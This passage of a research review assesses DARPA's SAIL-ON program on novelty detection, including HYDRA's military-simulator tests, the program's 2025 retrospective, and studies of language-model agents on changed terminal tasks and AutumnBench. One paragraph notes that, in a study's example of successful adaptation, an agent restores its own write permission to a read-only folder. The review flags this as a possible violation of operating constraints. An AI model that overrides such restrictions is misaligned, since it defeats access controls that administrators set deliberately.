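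Prediction worked better in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021), which compared levels containing the same novelty, a simpler problem than ranking different novelties. It generated 100 Angry Birds levels for each of three novelties and calculated how hard the novelty would be to detect in each level. Human players detected each novelty less often in the levels rated harder. For one novelty, every player detected it in the easy levels and none did in the hard ones.

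### A limit in principle or a gap in the evidence?

By the end of the program, DARPA still did not have the measure of difficulty it had asked for. Holder and colleagues concluded that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, because no clear set of independent variables determines it. They added that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities.

For the claim about variables, they cite only the 2022 version of Doctor and colleagues' framework, which proposes measures without testing how well they predict agents' results. The 2023 version still lists as an open question whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average. The conclusion therefore fairly describes what the program had found but doesn't show that prediction is impossible.

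The Monopoly results show that the program's difficulty labels were unreliable. The solver from Arizona State and Tufts, for example, won more games with hard representation novelties than with easy ones. But the labels were rough categories, so their failure doesn't rule out a better measure.

Differences between players are stronger evidence that there is a limit in principle to predicting difficulty. In the *NovPhy* experiments, people did best when the slingshot moved to the other side and worst with magnetic objects, while the DQN Adapt agent failed with the moved slingshot and did well with magnetic objects. Even with more data, no single difficulty ranking of these two novelties could be right for both players.

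A measure that ignores the agent can still identify some extreme cases, but predictions between the extremes have to take the agent into account. One extreme case is a sideways force on the cart in CartPole that is stronger than the agent's push, which will make every agent fail. Holder and colleagues think it is worth looking for other features that make adaptation fundamentally harder.

There is not enough evidence to say whether such predictions would work. Anyone who knew that the agent relied on a trajectory planner written for the slingshot's usual position could have predicted its failure when the slingshot was moved. RED is meant to use this kind of information, since it starts from what a particular agent knows, but Alspector did not test it. In a proper test, researchers would predict the scores of several different agents on hidden novelties in more than one game, and record those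 predictions before the trials began.

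## The last phase: a military simulation and the program's lessons

By the end of SAIL-ON, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three of the program's domains and in a separate military domain, and to characterize each novelty in the agreed language. Holder and colleagues list these requirements in their retrospective but give no scores for the military domain. The published evidence on that domain comes mainly from a description of the simulated mission and a test of one agent.

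### Scenario Zero

The US Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific designed the domain with the Naval Research Laboratory and CUBRC, a research organization in Buffalo. Chadwick and colleagues give NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia as an example of novelty in war. Serbian forces relied so heavily on surface-to-air missiles and anti-aircraft guns that allied aircraft had to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find.

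In Scenario Zero, the first mission, an AI-controlled jet has to destroy an ammunition store near two missile launchers. The launchers normally have a fixed range, and the agent can complete the mission without losing the jet. If the range increases, the launchers shoot the jet down, and an agent that doesn't recognize the change keeps losing aircraft. Each mission is a "battle", and a series of battles is a "campaign", which corresponds to a trial in the other domains. Starting positions can vary from battle to battle, but a novelty begins only after a chosen battle.

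The possible novelties include a civilian town near the target, a decoy launcher, and an enemy jet that appears mid-mission. The launchers might also stop guarding the store and hunt the jet. Chadwick and colleagues left out changes that make the mission easier because they did not consider them important. They also did not focus on changes too small to matter, such as a missile that flies 51 km when the agent expects a maximum of 50.

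Each battle gets one of three scores:

| Score | Target destroyed | Friendly losses | Within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (win) | Yes | None | Yes |
| 0.5 (abort) | No | None | Yes |
| 0 (fail) | No | One or more | No |

The scale has no score for a battle in which the agent destroys the target but loses an aircraft, which happened when researchers tested an agent in the domain.

### HYDRA in the military simulator

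Four of the domain's designers worked with developers of HYDRA, the agent that repairs its own planning model, to adapt the agent to a larger mission. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* reports the results. In the mission, two aircraft must destroy a radar station in an area that also contains a missile launcher, other radars and several buildings. A surveillance drone supplies the enemy's positions at the start.

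In the earlier games, HYDRA compared its predictions with what happened at every step of a plan. In the military simulator, several aircraft act at once in continuous time, so the intermediate states rarely match those in the plan. The team therefore had HYDRA compare only the predicted and actual outcomes of each battle. They gave the most weight to losses, with each unexpectedly destroyed aircraft adding 10 to the inconsistency score. HYDRA could adjust five things in its model: areas of bad weather, no-fly zones, whether a protected site was close to the target, the range of each enemy's missiles, and how much damage an enemy could survive.

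The team ran campaigns of 20 battles, with a novelty beginning at a random point. They tested four types of novelty in the high-fidelity simulator:

| Type | Novelty | Target destroyed before novelty | Target destroyed after novelty | Aircraft survival after novelty | False alarms before novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A protected site is near the target | 100% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Agents | Enemy missiles have a longer range | 78% | 9% | 64% | 22% |
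| Relations | The target survives more damage | 83% | 64% | 93% | 17% |
| Environment | Severe weather affects part of the map | 100% | 71% | 100% | 0% |

The baseline agent never destroyed the target after any of these changes. HYDRA did much better against tougher targets and in bad weather. Its 5% for the protected site is also a good result, because the team designed it to abort attacks that would hit such a site. But against longer-range missiles, it saved most of its aircraft and almost never completed the mission.

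These results come from very few battles. For the longer-range missiles, 78% is seven of nine battles and 9% is one of 11, all from a single campaign of 20. The figures for tougher targets and bad weather could also come from one campaign each. HYDRA failed two of the nine ordinary battles in one campaign and one of six in another, and raised the same number of false alarms in each, so it probably mistook bad luck for novelty. The team lists its detection rate in both campaigns as 100%, but under SAIL-ON's rule neither would count as correctly detected, because HYDRA had raised an alarm before the change.

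The paper also describes the baseline in two ways, as the planner that came with the simulator and as HYDRA without detection or repair. Only a comparison with the second would isolate the effect of repair. The baseline destroyed the target in every ordinary battle, while HYDRA failed in some. The team attributes these failures to HYDRA's model of the high-fidelity simulator, which was not yet fully developed. This explanation suggests that the baseline was a different planner.

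HYDRA performed better in a simpler, medium-fidelity simulator, where the team tested six of the eight types of novelty, leaving out actions and interactions. It detected all six without false alarms, and its repairs took between 7 and 74 seconds. Bad weather required the most attempts. HYDRA could detect only that its aircraft had failed to arrive, so it had to guess where along the route the weather had stopped them. It needed three repairs, one after each of three battles, to find a weather zone three map squares from the start. The team had to add a memory of earlier guesses so that HYDRA wouldn't repeat them.

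Some of the researchers had helped design both the domain and its novelties, so this was not a hidden-novelty test like those in the program's other domains. The five adjustable parts of the model also closely match several of the changes the researchers tested. The results show that HYDRA's method can work in a more realistic simulator, but not how it would handle a change its developers had not anticipated.

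### The 2025 retrospective

Holder, Langley, Loyall and Senator published their retrospective in July 2025 as the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They drew five lessons from the program. Three concern the need for hidden tests, the difference between interactive and perceptual tasks, and the lack of a way to measure difficulty in advance. The other two concern what an agent has to know to recover from novelty.

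All four took part in the program. Chadwick and colleagues name Langley as one of two leaders of the Institute for Defense Analyses' work on the novelty hierarchy. The four therefore had access to evidence that outsiders lack, but also an interest in how the program would be judged. They don't attach scores to any of the lessons.

Readers can check some of the lessons against other papers. The Monopoly, CartPole and Angry Birds results measure both detection and performance, so readers can see whether better detection comes with better performance. The *NovPhy* results support the lesson on difficulty, because they show that a change can be easy for people but hard for an agent. The lesson on hidden tests is mostly a judgment about method, and the one on perceptual tasks follows largely from a classifier's inability to act. The claim about characterization is the hardest to check, because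 Holder and colleagues cite no experiment for it.

### Recovering without detecting the change

Holder and colleagues conclude that an agent can handle novelty through a mix of adaptability and resilience, the ability to maintain performance without adapting. They also say that performance after a novelty "does not directly depend on accurate novelty detection".

In the blind test in CartPole3D, for example, the agent detected every attack by the flying balls but did no better than the baseline. It missed nearly all the interaction novelties but still outscored the baseline on them. The Monopoly solver likewise won most of its games with hard representation novelties, although it usually failed to detect them.

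Such comparisons don't show that detection is useless, because detection and performance can appear unrelated across novelties even if detecting a particular change would help an agent deal with it. A mild change may be hard to detect because it has little effect, while a devastating one may be obvious but impossible to overcome. A better test is to run the same agent on the same novelties with its detector on and off. When Coltrane's developers did this in Monopoly, most of the gain came from two changes that created large opportunities, so detection helped when the agent had a valuable way to respond.

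The lesson also combines two uses of detection, since an agent may report a change to the evaluators or use an internal alarm to start adapting. Holder and colleagues' conclusion is convincing for reported detection, but some agents cannot adapt without an internal alarm. HYDRA needs one to start its search for a repair, although the Monopoly solver can update its formula without one.

Holder and colleagues conclude that agents must divide limited resources between detecting a novelty and accommodating it, and must balance exploring for novelty with exploiting what they find. That is reasonable advice if the only aim is to complete the task, but a military user may also want the agent to report the novelty. An agent that happens to fly around a longer-range missile protects its own aircraft but leaves other pilots unaware of the threat.

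### Does an agent need to know what changed?

Agent teams developed methods for characterizing novelty, but Holder and colleagues report that this "did not significantly enhance an agent's ability to adapt". HYDRA's military test shows one possible reason. In the medium-fidelity simulator, the team introduced an advanced enemy jet as an event novelty and a change in where enemy aircraft patrolled as a goal novelty. HYDRA had no adjustable parameter for enemy aircraft. When it lost a plane, it concluded that the missile launcher's range had grown and planned a route farther from the launcher. The new route also happened to avoid the enemy jets.

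HYDRA destroyed the target in every battle after both changes, but aircraft survival was only 50%. It had the same results when the missile range really increased and its diagnosis was correct. In these campaigns, the wrong explanation was as useful as the right one because both led to a similar detour. The results might differ if the jets moved to the new route, since HYDRA would still be trying to avoid the launcher.

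Whether the lesson holds depends on what counts as characterization. In the last phase, agents had to identify a novelty's type in the hierarchy. A label such as "agent novelty" doesn't give a planner a missile's range, so it may add little. A more specific description can help a great deal, and if HYDRA's correction of the cart's mass in CartPole counts as characterization, the lesson is too broad.

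Holder and colleagues still say that characterization can help an agent choose how to adapt, and that future systems should work out why a situation is novel and what has to change. They consider this especially relevant where safety is critical, as in medical diagnosis. Their conclusion therefore seems to apply only to the methods that SAIL-ON's teams built.

Scheirer gives characterization a more important role. He argues that detection is not useful by itself and that an agent must characterize a novelty to tell whether it is harmless or needs a response. This requires estimating regret. The agent may then adapt by changing its decisions or by learning to ignore the novelty.

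One of Coltrane's failures in PolyCraft supports his view. Its planner probably wouldn't have run out of time if the agent had recognized that the new material of the outer walls didn't matter. Trials that contain only harmful changes give an agent little opportunity to benefit from distinguishing changes that matter from those that don't. Chadwick and colleagues' decision not to focus on trivial changes would have limited that opportunity in the military domain.

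An agent can sometimes sort novelties by their consequences without knowing what they are. HYDRA does this crudely by giving a lost aircraft more weight than an error in a target's remaining strength. Scheirer's claim that characterization is necessary is therefore too strong. However, HYDRA had to lose an aircraft before it responded to the longer-range missiles, whereas an agent that could recognize an improved launcher from its appearance might avoid the loss.

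A fair test would run the same agent with and without characterization on a mix of harmful, helpful and harmless changes. It would also record what the agent lost before it recovered.

### Systems that improve through disruption

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024), Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should go beyond robustness and recovery to become antifragile, which means adapting quickly to adverse events and getting better at handling them, as the immune system does. Three of the four researchers had led SAIL-ON teams, including those behind the Monopoly and PolyCraft testbeds.

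An antifragile agent gets better at dealing with later changes because it has dealt with earlier ones. A higher score after a novelty is not enough to show this. HYDRA's score in PolyCraft rose when trees began to yield more logs, but the change had made the task easier.

SAIL-ON's trials could not measure antifragility, because resetting the agent between trials erased any improvement in its ability to adapt. To test for it, evaluators could give an agent ten different novelties in a row without resetting it, then compare its recovery from the tenth with that of a fresh copy that had faced only the tenth.

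The goal of antifragility also conflicts with the program's acceptance of resilience, because an agent that never adapts cannot improve with experience. A user who expects only a few mild changes might still reasonably prefer such an agent. The case for antifragility is stronger for an agent that will stay in service for years and face repeated disruptions.

### Later programs and practical use

Each SAIL-ON agent adapted alone and had to discover changes for itself. DARPA's Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL) program studied how learning agents can share what they know. Holder and colleagues say that it advanced collaborative learning, and they want open-world agents to share experiences in areas such as disaster response, military operations and cybersecurity. In the missile scenario, for example, all the agents could then learn about the new range from the loss of one aircraft.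 Sharing could also spread mistakes, such as HYDRA's incorrect inference that a launcher, rather than enemy jets, had caused losses.

Smart Information Flow Technologies, the company that built OpenMIND, continued its work in a small-business research project. According to Inknowvation's description, the project builds on an earlier effort called REPAIR and broadens its definition of resilience to include detecting, characterizing and accommodating novelty. The description also says OpenMIND had been successful in SAIL-ON's evaluations, but the description is promotional and is not evidence that anyone used the agent outside research.

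DARPA originally planned to demonstrate the program's systems in a military domain, not to deploy them. The official web page, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty*, now lists the program as complete. There is no clear public evidence that any SAIL-ON agent entered operational service. The team that adapted HYDRA to the military simulator called the result a prototype. It could repair its model only after a battle ended, and the team listed adapting during a mission as future work.

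## Whether foundation-model agents handle novelty better

SAIL-ON's agents could adapt only within limits. HYDRA could adjust only the numbers its designers had picked, and RAPid-Learn needed about a hundred games to confirm a way around one failed step. Around the time the program ended, researchers began to build agents on foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data such as web text and images. In principle these agents avoid both limits, because a language model can describe almost any change in words and can revise a plan after reading an error message.

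A foundation-model agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model a text description of the task and the current situation, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever the agent learns during the task is in that text. In *AdaPlanner* (2023), an early example, the agent refined its plan in response to feedback from the environment but still needed a few expert demonstrations to solve complex tasks.

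Holder and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could help open-world AI systems bring in new knowledge in real time, reason adaptively, communicate with other agents and explain themselves. They recommended hybrids that combine a language model's reasoning with fast adaptation based on sensor data. They cited no experiment for this forecast.

### Results on the program's own games

There seems to be no published study that puts a language-model agent through a SAIL-ON trial. The nearest results test parts of the problem.

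*DeepPHY* (2025) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on the ordinary version of Angry Birds. The models received a description of the level and a history of their earlier shots, and chose one shot at a time. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 41.18% of levels, compared with 64.71% for human non-experts. These percentages match 7 and 11 successes out of 17, or multiples of those numbers, so the gap may come from only a few levels. The models sometimes hit an exposed pig directly but struggled to bring down structures through chain reactions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and newer models may play better.

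A Minecraft study provides some evidence that a small language model can fail to correct its false beliefs. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B what each item in the game requires. The model left out some requirements and invented items. When the researchers told it that an attempt had failed, it often repeated the mistake.

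Their agent, XENON, therefore lets the model draft the requirements and suggest actions, but an ordinary program makes the corrections. For each item, the program counts how often each of three actions (mine, craft and smelt) has succeeded, $S$, and failed, $F$. It rules out an action when

$$F \geq S + x_0$$

where $x_0$ is a tolerance that the designers set. Once it has ruled out all three actions, it concludes that the list of required items is wrong. It then tries a new list based on similarly named items that the agent has already obtained.

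Lee and colleagues report that XENON learned the game's requirements better than earlier agents, including when the researchers modified the rules. But its counting rule is better at correcting beliefs that were wrong from the start than beliefs that become wrong later. If an action had worked 20 times before a change, it would have to fail at least 20 times before the program ruled it out. In a SAIL-ON trial, a long run of ordinary games before the change would therefore make the agent slower to adapt.

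A language model might also turn newly learned behaviors into operators for the planner, a problem that RAPid-Learn left open. It could write each operator's conditions and effects directly in PDDL. There appears to be no published test of this idea on PolyCraft or NovelGym. XENON doesn't test it, because its model only chooses among three fixed actions.

### Terminal tasks with a broken assumption

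The most direct test of how language-model agents cope with an unannounced change uses software tasks rather than games. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. For example, an agent might assume that it can write files to a certain folder, so the researchers made that folder read-only and left the instructions and grading unchanged.

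Their software, AGNI, uses the language model GPT-5.5 to produce such changes:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task several times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The model examines the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them.
3. It proposes changes that would break an assumption, and then programs them.
4. AGNI checks that the original reference solution now fails and that an adapted one works.
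5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds and every successful attempt involved adapting to the change.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of ordinary and changed tasks, with five attempts at each. The table gives success rates for two of the three task collections. Endless Terminals is generally the easier of the two for these models. The "share kept" is the changed-task rate divided by the ordinary rate.

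| Model | Endless Terminals, ordinary | Changed | Share kept | Terminal-Bench 2, ordinary | Changed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% | 88.8% | 79.7% | 90% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% | 73.8% | 61.4% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 66.0% | 54.0% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% | 75.9% | 46.6% | 61% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% | 40.0% | 16.6% | 42% |
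| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% | 28.0% | 13.3% | 48% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% | 21.1% | 6.9% | 33% |

Every model did worse after the change, but the best ones still solved about three-quarters of the changed Endless Terminals tasks. Performance on the ordinary tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini solved slightly more ordinary Endless Terminals tasks than Kimi-2.6, but its success rate fell 33 percentage points after the change, while Kimi's fell 18. GPT-5.4-mini had the larger drop despite the advantage of running at high reasoning effort, while Kimi ran at medium.

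Using GPT-5.5 to build the tests affects its score in both directions. The changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 made, which may lower its score, but AGNI discarded every changed task that GPT-5.5 never solved, which raises it. AGNI also discarded changes that an agent could ignore and still succeed, so the results show how agents cope with changes that affect the task, and would overstate how much a random change to a computer would hurt their performance.

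The design also differs from a SAIL-ON trial in that the change is present from the start and each attempt stands alone. The agent's assumptions come from training rather than from a series of ordinary tasks, so the study doesn't measure whether the agent would notice that a familiar task had changed.

### Noticing the change

Singh and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to read attempts at changed Endless Terminals tasks and mark how far each agent got. The judge found that the GPT-5.5 agent recognized the change in 80.6% of attempts and the Grok-4.20 agent in 80.0%. These rates are high, but terminals often print an error message when something goes wrong, while a biased die in Monopoly produces no such signal. The judge also reviewed only changed tasks, so there is no false-alarm rate, which is needed to interpret detection scores in SAIL-ON.

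*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test of detection. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, each with its own rules. An agent first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no reward, and can reset it at any time. In the change-detection task, it then enters a version in which one rule changes partway through, and must identify the step at which the rule changed. It gets full credit for the right step, partial credit for a later one and nothing for an earlier one. This scoring is close to SAIL-ON's rule for a correctly detected trial, but the agent in AutumnBench knows a change is coming.

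The benchmark has two other tasks. In one, the agent chooses which of six images belongs in a hidden part of the grid, and in the other, it plans a route to a target arrangement.

| Model | Change detection | Hidden region | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
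| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether newer models had caught up. It planned much better than the earlier models but was no better at detecting changes. Each model had one attempt per world, so the change-detection scores have a standard error of up to about 6 points, which makes the order of the top three unreliable.

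People scored 90.2% over all three tasks and beat the five original models on each. For each problem, the researchers collected 20 attempts and used the 80th-percentile score, to exclude people who had made little effort. The human score for a problem would therefore be 100% even if only five of the 20 participants solved it, so the 90.2% figure does not describe a typical participant. The human advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

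The way the models explored may explain some of their failures. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset button in 31 of the 43 worlds. People reset every world at least once and then tended to repeat a similar series of actions, which helps isolate the effect of a single change. People also triggered 92.5% of the worlds' rules while exploring, compared with 69.3% to 82.5% for the models. An agent is unlikely to notice a change in a rule it has never seen take effect. But limited exploration can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 4 Sonnet triggered the most rules of the five original models and still had the second-lowest change-detection score among them.

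Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the true rules of every world, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three tasks. Besides knowing the rules, an agent has to choose actions that would reveal a change, and in the 17 worlds with random events it has to distinguish a new rule from chance.

Recognizing an unfamiliar sight is easier for models. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro was given 500 frames of an agent exploring one room of a maze, then correctly identified frames from another part of the maze as new. In Boult and colleagues' terms, this is novelty in the observations; the maze's rules stayed the same.

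ARC-AGI-3 is a related benchmark made up of unfamiliar games that an agent has to learn by playing. Leading models scored below 1% at its release in March 2026, though that figure doesn't cover newer models. Even a high score would not show that an agent can detect novelty, because the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent notices a change in a familiar game.

### Explaining the change and recovering from it

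The terminal study gives clearer evidence on characterization. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized changes about equally often, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. Singh and colleagues conclude that recognition alone does not explain how well a model adapts, which is right for the comparison between these two models. However, most of GPT-5.5's own failures probably came from not recognizing the change, since it failed 25.5% of the changed tasks and missed the change in 19.4% of attempts.

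The researchers also measured what an agent gains from knowing the change in advance. They added an exact description of it to the instructions, with no advice on how to respond. The share of the lost performance that this recovers is

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{told}} - P_{\text{changed}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}} - P_{\text{changed}}}$$

where each $P$ is a success rate. If an agent solves 90% of ordinary tasks, 60% of changed ones and 81% of changed ones when told about the change, then $\rho$ is 21/30, or 0.7. The average for the models was 0.717, with a range from 0.592 to 0.821.

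This result qualifies Holder and colleagues' lesson that characterization did little to help SAIL-ON's agents adapt. An accurate, specific description greatly helped language-model agents. It may have helped partly because it came before the agent had wasted any effort, whereas an agent's own diagnosis comes later and can be wrong. Agents given the description still suffered 28% of the loss, which is evidence that adapting can be difficult even when the agent knows what has changed.

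The clearest advantage of language-model agents is in accommodation, because they can recover within a single attempt. The models that adapted best took only 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on average on changed tasks than on ordinary ones. The weaker models took less than one extra turn, but they more often repeated a failed approach or gave up early. No SAIL-ON agent has attempted these tasks, so the comparison with the program's slower-learning agents is only suggestive. The study also didn't test whether an agent remembers the change. In a SAIL-ON trial the novelty persists from game to game, and an agent that starts each game with an empty context would have to rediscover it every time.

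More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate on changed Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. But Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

Singh and colleagues also tried to train models to adapt. They started with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and used reinforcement learning.

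| Training of Qwen3-8B | Ordinary tasks solved | Changed tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| The same tasks in ordinary and changed versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with the model naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Training on ordinary tasks mostly improved performance on ordinary tasks, and the gap between ordinary and changed tasks grew. Training on changed tasks helped much more, as did having the model label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising. The test tasks were new, but AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned what AGNI's changes are like. On TB-Lite, a separate collection of tasks, the success rate on changed versions was 2.7% with ordinary training and only 5.0% with paired training.

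A higher recovery score is also not always better. In the researchers' example of successful adaptation, an agent restores its permission to write to the read-only folder. If an administrator had locked the folder deliberately, the agent would have overridden that restriction. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating operating constraints, and they recommend evaluating how it behaves as well as whether it succeeds.

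### What the models have already read

Keeping novelties secret from developers, as SAIL-ON did, works less well with foundation models, which may have learned about the novelties during pretraining. Minecraft is the clearest example. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) notes that Minecraft agents use a language model mainly for its knowledge of how to acquire items. A fence around the trees was a serious obstacle for Coltrane, but a model trained on text about Minecraft has probably learned that players can break fences.

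Monopoly has the same problem. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* points out that the prices and rents of every property are public. A model that has memorized them could detect a changed price on its first turn, without first playing an ordinary game. Some of the program's sample novelties, such as extra dice, are also public, so they would no longer be a fair test.

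Prior knowledge can also work against an agent. In PolyCraft, crafting an axe takes more effort than it saves, but a model trained on advice for ordinary Minecraft might craft one anyway. The model might also raise false alarms before anything changes, because PolyCraft's normal task includes a pogo stick, which ordinary Minecraft lacks, and so already differs from its training data. Under SAIL-ON's rules, an agent loses the whole trial if it reports novelty even once too early. The danger of misleading prior knowledge is real, since Lee and colleagues' small model kept its wrong assumptions about the game despite feedback.

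To predict how an agent will handle something unfamiliar, a researcher needs to know whether it adapted to earlier novelties or already knew about them from training, but outsiders usually can't check what a foundation model's training data covered. A user can reasonably say that the source of an agent's knowledge doesn't matter if the agent does its job. Broad knowledge is a form of resilience, and people also brought a lifetime of experience with wind and falling objects to NovPhy.

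The available results are consistent with a large effect of prior knowledge. The models did fairly well in terminals, a familiar setting, and poorly at detecting changes in AutumnBench's invented worlds. However, the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from pretraining.

### A like-for-like test

A fair comparison would keep SAIL-ON's trial and add controls for what the model already knows:

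1. **Two versions of each game.** Evaluators run Monopoly or the pogo-stick task under its usual names, and again with invented names and altered recipes or prices. The underlying structure stays the same, so a large drop in the disguised version would point to remembered knowledge.
2. **New novelties.** An outside team writes the changes and includes some that contradict common knowledge of the game. The agent has no web access. If a company hosts the model, sending it the game also reveals the novelty to that company, so evaluators should run the model themselves or retire each novelty after use.
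3. **An unannounced change in a series.** The agent plays ordinary games first and can keep notes from one game to the next. Evaluators erase the notes between trials. Some trials contain no novelty at all, to measure false alarms.
4. **Several comparison agents.** These include the usual baseline agent, a SAIL-ON agent such as HYDRA, the same language model without notes, and the same model with an exact description of the change. The version without notes shows how much the agent gains from learning across games.
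5. **Separate scores.** The program's existing metrics cover detection and recovery, but evaluators should also report each agent's own performance before the change. For characterization, they could ask the agent to predict the results of a few actions in the changed game. This avoids arguments over which of the eight types a novelty belongs to.

Such a test would be expensive because it would require many model calls. Evaluators need about 80 trials per agent to reliably distinguish a 60% detection rate from an 80% one. At 50 games per trial, that is 4,000 games. A pogo-stick game takes roughly 60 actions, so an agent that calls its model before every action would make about 240,000 calls. A hybrid could call the model only when a plan fails, but it would miss changes that cause no failure, such as a tree that yields extra logs.
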